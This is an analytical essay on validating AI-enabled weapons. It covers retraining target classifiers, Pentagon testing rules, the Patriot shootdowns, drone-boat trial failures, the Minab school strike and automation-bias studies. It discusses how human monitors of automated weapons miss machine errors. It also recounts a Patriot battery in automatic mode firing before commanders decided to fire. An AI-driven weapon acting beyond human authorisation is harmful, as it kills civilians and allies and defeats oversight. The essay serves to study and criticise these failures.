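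The directive's most demanding retesting provision may not cover retraining either. Under that provision, the whole system may need a new operational test if a change affects how a weapon can move between operating states, such as searching and attacking. Retraining changes which objects send the drone from searching to attacking, but it need not add any states or routes between them. Testers must still do "appropriate" testing after any change to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse, but the directive does not say whether recognising a bus is a critical safety feature.

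Tyres on tanks are clearly a new countermeasure, but a change in enemy tactics does not trigger a new senior review unless the drone is also modified. The directive requires the military services to watch for such changes, and the service that owns the drone must run more tests if it decides they are needed.

### Six weeks in Ukraine

All of this takes time, and the war in Ukraine suggests there may be little of it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it but only 6% effective six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported Ukrainian assessments that described a slower fall, over months. In June 2025 the British government, announcing a deal to share battlefield technology with Ukraine, said drone technology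 was evolving every six weeks on average.

Neither six-week figure measures how often anyone retrains a targeting model. Excalibur navigates by satellite and does not recognise targets, and the British figure covers drone technology generally. Many of Ukraine's AI-assisted drones also leave the choice of target to a pilot, and the software steers the last stretch in case jamming cuts the link. Still, a classifier that depends on how tanks look is at least as easy to disrupt as a satellite receiver. Participants at the Lieber Institute's symposium thought armies should sometimes update such software "in hours, not weeks or months".

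A simple model shows what the delay costs. Suppose that changes serious enough to matter arrive at random, once every six weeks on average. The chance that none arrives in *t* weeks is

e^(−*t*/6)

If an army takes two weeks to retrain, test and approve a model, there is a 72% chance that the drone will face the same kind of enemy it was tested against. If the army takes twelve weeks, the chance is 14%. An army that tests slowly will therefore usually field an outdated model, and its drones will fly past tanks that then kill its own soldiers. An army that updates every few days will field models that have barely been tested, and these may attack buses carrying passengers.

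Delivery is no longer the slow part of updating military software. According to *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and a warship's critical systems can now "get smarter overnight with a download". Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask whether the Pentagon's purchasing procedures can keep up with models and data that keep changing. They examine the route the Pentagon prefers for buying all its software.

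### Forbidding weapons to learn in service

Armies could forbid in-service learning, at least in the part of a weapon that chooses targets. They would lose little at present, since they mostly field models that don't learn after deployment. Lundgren and Wood doubt that learning weapons could ever get the testing they need. Their doubt is most convincing for in-service learning, and it is fair to blame the technology for this part of the problem.

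European aviation has taken the same approach for now. The second version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning, issued in March 2024, covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval. The agency's first formal proposal for AI rules, in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which models learn from data that engineers have collected. Retraining a model after approval then counts as a change to the approved design. Under Europe's ordinary aviation rules, a manufacturer with the right approval can sign off a minor change itself, but EASA normally has to approve a major change, which is one with an appreciable effect on airworthiness.

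Aircraft makers can accept this because runways and weather change slowly. For a weapon, a ban on in-service learning makes the tyre problem harder, because the drone cannot adapt until engineers update it.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for future changes along with the device. Congress gave it clear authority to do this in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and install each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Some updates may install automatically.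 A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A plan for the desert drone might let the contractor add pictures of disguised tanks, but not a new kind of target. It could require the new version to fail on no more than a set number of civilian vehicles in each group and to pass every case on a protected list. It could also require testers from outside the programme office to hold the test pictures. Officials would argue about these limits once, in peacetime, rather than each time soldiers at the front were waiting. The plan would also define in advance what "substantially differ" means for the drone, or what counts as a "material change" under Hegseth's counter-drone memo. This part of the problem supports people who blame the rules, because the Pentagon could write such plans without any new technology.

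The medical comparison has limits because an enemy, unlike a tumour, will look for changes that the plan does not cover. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, whereas a military department would be approving its own plan and would be under pressure to interpret it generously in a war.

### Retesting every update

Somebody has to test each new version, with or without a plan, and automation can do much of the work. Directive 3000.09 already requires automated tools "whenever feasible". Under the Department of War's new software rules, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), operational testers are to accept validated automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. For the drone, a computer could run all the stored film through a new classifier overnight and list every case that used to pass and now fails.

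*DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, goes further. It criticizes Directive 3000.09 for requiring extensive testing after any software change, and claims that AI "can eliminate defense software testing". The loaded buses are a good reason not to eliminate that testing.

Frequent updates also wear down the statistics, because a model right at the unacceptable limit still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing at 95% confidence. If the contractor submits 20 such models in a year, and testers use fresh pictures for each, the chance that at least one gets through is

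1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testers can set a stricter standard for each update, but then they need more pictures.

Automatic tests also depend on knowing which version is on which drone. The September 2026 rules require software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The passage is about using AI to write software, so it may cover programmers' tools and not the drone's classifier, though its stated purpose of tracing "AI-driven components" suggests a wider reading. The rules more clearly require teams to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in use. Under the test manual, test plans should also include the versions of data and models. If a drone attacks a loaded bus, investigators will need to know which version of the classifier it was running and whether that version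 had failed on loaded buses before.

Good records also allow a fielded system to return to an earlier version if a new one goes wrong, an ability the test manual calls for. With a frozen model, the earlier test evidence then applies in full, because the same parameters give the same scores. The earlier version's errors with tyres also return. Most of this work supports the view that testing is the bottleneck, since armies already know how to keep film, compare versions and record results, but need to pay people to do it.

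### Approvals that expire

Only a software change triggers a regression test, so changes by the enemy would not prompt one. An approval with an end date would force a review even if the software stayed the same. If the drone's approval for unaided searching lapsed after six weeks, the Army would need recent footage from the front to renew it, and that footage would show the tyres and the luggage.

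If an approval expired in the middle of a battle and left soldiers without a weapon, their commander would ask for a waiver. It would be better for the drone to lose only its riskiest task. It could still attack tanks that an operator had selected, but could not search for tanks on its own.

A fixed date is also a rough guess at when conditions will change. The test manual calls for timely detection of "data drift", which is distribution shift in a fielded system. Engineers could suspend an approval when, say, the share of objects that score close to the threshold doubles. A scouting drone can bring back the footage they need for this, but a drone that destroys itself in its attack loses its records unless it transmits them first, which jamming may prevent.

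A new disguise also can't be filmed until someone has encountered it. On the first day that tanks appear covered in tyres, or families under fire load their roofs in a way nobody has recorded, even an army that retests overnight has no images to test with.

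## What failures in trials and in war show, and whether human supervisors catch them

The last safeguard is usually a person who can stop the weapon when it encounters something that no tester has filmed. Armed forces have supervised highly automated weapons for decades, so there is some evidence of how well people do this. The best-documented failure did not involve machine learning.

### The Patriot shootdowns

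The American air-defence system Patriot tracks objects by radar, and its software uses written criteria, such as speed and flight path, to classify each one as an aircraft or some kind of missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

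The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it found several weaknesses. The system that identifies allied aircraft by their replies to a coded radio signal performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also got little information from other radars. Their procedures were mostly automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

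The war was nothing like that. Nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot fired at all nine missiles and almost certainly stopped at least eight. It shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 sorties, which sounds excellent. But American units fired at only eleven objects in all, and two of them were friendly:

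2 / 11 ≈ 18%

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and they are consistent with anything from about 2% to 52%. But the same arithmetic applies to a classifier that encounters 100 buses for every tank.

A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. Engineers could read every rule, but somebody still had to check whether the rules suited where the Army would use them.

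In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that a series of operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the technology failed in war. Developers did not fully fix it, and the warnings did not reach the crews' training. The Army assumed that crews would compensate but never tested whether they could. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Army investigators also criticised training for emphasising "rote drills", and the branch tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

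Testers could easily have checked the assumption by showing crews friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles and counting how often the crews held fire. By the zero-failure rule, 29 such trials without a mistake would have shown with 95% confidence that crews caught more than 90% of these errors, if the trials were independent and put crews under the same time pressure as combat.

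The Army later revised the software and ran a new operational test, which finished in 2006. Hawley reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for, but the request to release it mostly did not address these problems. This is strong evidence that armies can misuse test results they already have. More trials would have helped little unless somebody had the authority to delay the system based on the results.

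### Drone boats and other trial failures

Most publicly known recent trial failures involve how autonomous vehicles move and communicate. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, describes two accidents in US Navy tests. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

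An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. Part of the problem was poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software that controlled them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. Nobody has published a finding that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company defends the software.

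These faults look like the ones engineers find when they put separately tested parts together. Simple protections could have prevented at least one of the accidents, since keeping a boat's engine off while it is under tow does not require target recognition. The trial was useful because it found these faults before a war, but it was supposed to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, and the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which built the towed boat and one of the two that collided. BlackSea was making dozens of boats a month, so the Navy would have had to fix more of them if it had found the fault later.

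The Wall Street Journal reported similar trouble at Anduril, Luckey's company, in November 2025. More than a dozen boats running its software had stopped in the water during a Navy exercise that May, and a trial of its drone interceptor in August had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing. That is a fair answer if the trials take place before troops receive the weapon and engineers repeat them with the corrected version.

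The boats' failures support the complaint about late testing, and perhaps one about hurried purchases. They are not much evidence about whether machine learning can identify targets, because a boat could pass every one of these trials and still attack a ferry by mistake.

### Drones that home on targets in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots usually choose the target themselves and let software steer the drone only in the last stretch of flight. Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If so, a unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit now needs one or two.

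These figures come from reports by people involved with the drones, not from controlled trials. They also measure how well the software follows an object that a person has already chosen, so a high hit rate doesn't show that the software could distinguish a tank from a bus.

The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without human oversight. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. Neither source gave a count of correct and mistaken attacks, and no independent investigator appears to have published one.

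Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is some evidence that camouflage defeats recognition, but it covers only missed targets and doesn't show how often drones attack civilians. The same article cites 2024 Pentagon data on Maven, the US military's system for analysing intelligence and supporting targeting. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since.

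### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put them at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported.

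A human chain of command approved the strike on the school, and Tomahawks fly to a location that people have selected, so no autonomous weapon chose the target. Staff had earlier used Maven to organise intelligence and plan attacks, but Maven is targeting-support software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who described an accumulation of small failures to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite pictures showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not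 connected to the main database.

The New York Times had reported earlier that targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. Commercial pictures from that time, about 2019, already showed signs of it, so either the staff's pictures were older than reported or nobody recognised the signs. The published inquiry might show which.

Staff also had little time. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cuts had reduced the units that protect civilians, and those units never reviewed the site. If comparing a target with a recent picture takes half an hour, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours of work, or about 25 hours for twenty analysts. The military could have done this check if it had kept enough people and allowed them one more day.

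Officials said some people at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the company built tools to recheck the intelligence and flag anything that should disqualify a target.

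In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were responsible. The later account does not really contradict this, because people can be to blame for wrongly expecting software to do a check it did not do. Available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. It is also not publicly known how much Maven contributed to putting the school on the target list, or whether a slower process without it would have used the same outdated database entry.

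A fact-finding mission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on a school in Iran was a war crime. The Pentagon's investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As far as is publicly known, the report is still unpublished.

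Minab is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons but good evidence about validation. Maven could have worked as its contract specified while its users believed it did more. Testers could have discovered this by planting a few outdated entries in a practice target list and seeing whether anyone caught them. The rules also matter, because none of the extra reviews for autonomous weapons applied.

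### Failures that nobody publishes

These cases are a biased sample. Armies keep most weapon faults secret, and the faults that become public usually killed allies, killed many civilians, or were recorded on video. Suppose weapons wrongly hit ten allied vehicles and 100 civilian ones, and the public learns of half the allied cases and 2% of the civilian ones. Newspapers would then report five allied cases and two civilian ones, and readers would conclude that the weapons mostly hit allies.

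The sample is also mostly American, because auditors, journalists and Congress scrutinize weapons programs in the United States. China and Russia have published almost nothing comparable, so the scarcity of reported failures there is not evidence that their weapons work better.

Supervisors' successes tend to go unrecorded too. If a Patriot crew overrules the software and spares a friendly aircraft, there is no wreck to investigate. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. He had minutes to think, he doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. His case shows that supervisors can catch errors, which a count of disasters alone would leave out.

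### Experiments on automated advice

Experiments largely avoid this problem, because researchers record correct decisions as well as mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

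This tendency is called automation bias. The students in the simulator were not trained soldiers, but professionals are also susceptible. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

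That comparison is between scans with right and wrong advice, not between advised and unadvised doctors, so differences between the scans could explain part of the fall from 82% to 46%. The fall is still very large. Experience helped a good deal, but it did not make the radiologists' judgments independent of the advice.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, and some could then change it after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was, and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

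People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If soldiers are like the study's participants, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse supervisors than no course at all, and the Army would have to train them well past that point. However, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with nobody's life at risk. The study is good evidence that in many countries knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it, but it can't be used to estimate how often a tired air-defence crew would make mistakes.

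### When a supervisor should believe the software

A supervisor with calibrated trust might rely on a drone on clear mornings and check it carefully in dust. A supervisor who is moderately suspicious of it in all conditions is badly calibrated, even if that level of suspicion is right on average.

To judge how far to trust the system, human supervisors need separate results for each set of conditions, a way to tell which conditions apply, and feedback on their decisions. Patriot crews almost never saw the software make a mistake before the war, because their drills did not include its known faults.

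Testers can express a supervisor's contribution quite simply. Let *e* be the probability that the software identifies a civilian vehicle as a target, and *m* the probability that the supervisor approves the attack once it has. Then

wrong attacks per civilian vehicle = *e* × *m*

Suppose *e* is one in 100. If the supervisor approves one in ten of these mistakes, the result is one wrong attack in 1,000 vehicles. But *m* has to come from cases where the software is wrong, and these may be hard for people too. If they mostly happen in dust, and the supervisor looks at the same dusty picture, she might approve eight in ten:

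0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or one in 125

A supervisor who sees only the system's own data would be a poor safeguard against these failures, even with plenty of time and no bias. Giving her an independent source of information would help much more than adding another person to watch the same screen. For Patriot, that source could have been a link to another radar, and at Minab, a recent photograph. Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites.

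A crew with ten seconds to decide has no time to phone an air base and ask whether a Tornado is returning. Commanders can give crews more time by checking targets before the battle, or by setting aside safe routes for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. But crews cannot always wait, because if a missile really is coming, delay may kill people on the ground. An army might let the weapon fire automatically at fast objects on a steep path and require a person's approval for everything else.

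Better software can also make a supervisor worse. Suppose engineers halve *e* to one in 200, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees a mistake, starts approving 60% of mistakes instead of 20%. Wrong attacks would rise from one in 500 vehicles to about one in 333. These figures are invented, but Brookings similarly warns that improving one member of a human-machine team may not improve the team, and that testing each member separately does not show how they will perform together.

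Armies could measure *m* by planting mistakes in exercises. Airports already test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Testers could similarly insert recordings of buses labelled as tanks into drone operators' exercises, run at the pace of a real battle, and show operators afterwards which ones they missed. An approval that relies on human supervision should include a measured value of *m*, because an untested supervisor can't make up for missing evidence about the classifier.

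### Monitoring attacks that AI begins

The US military may soon ask more of supervisors. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. NDTV reported that the doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

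The doctrine also directs the military to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and expands its guidance on reducing civilian harm. Commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. The doctrine acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process, so they are not necessarily a response to Minab.

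The Pentagon official who said that a human is always in the loop was answering questions about this doctrine. The official added that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement is compatible with a doctrine about a possible future, but it does not guarantee that present practice will continue.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval. If a human has to start each attack, a lapse of attention means that no attack takes place, but if AI starts it and the human can only step in, the same lapse lets the attack go ahead. The students in the flight simulator were monitoring in this way when they missed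 41% of the problems their aid had not announced.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how this may have happened with Patriot. In his account of the F/A-18's loss, commanders saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered a battery to ready its launchers. They had not yet decided to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.
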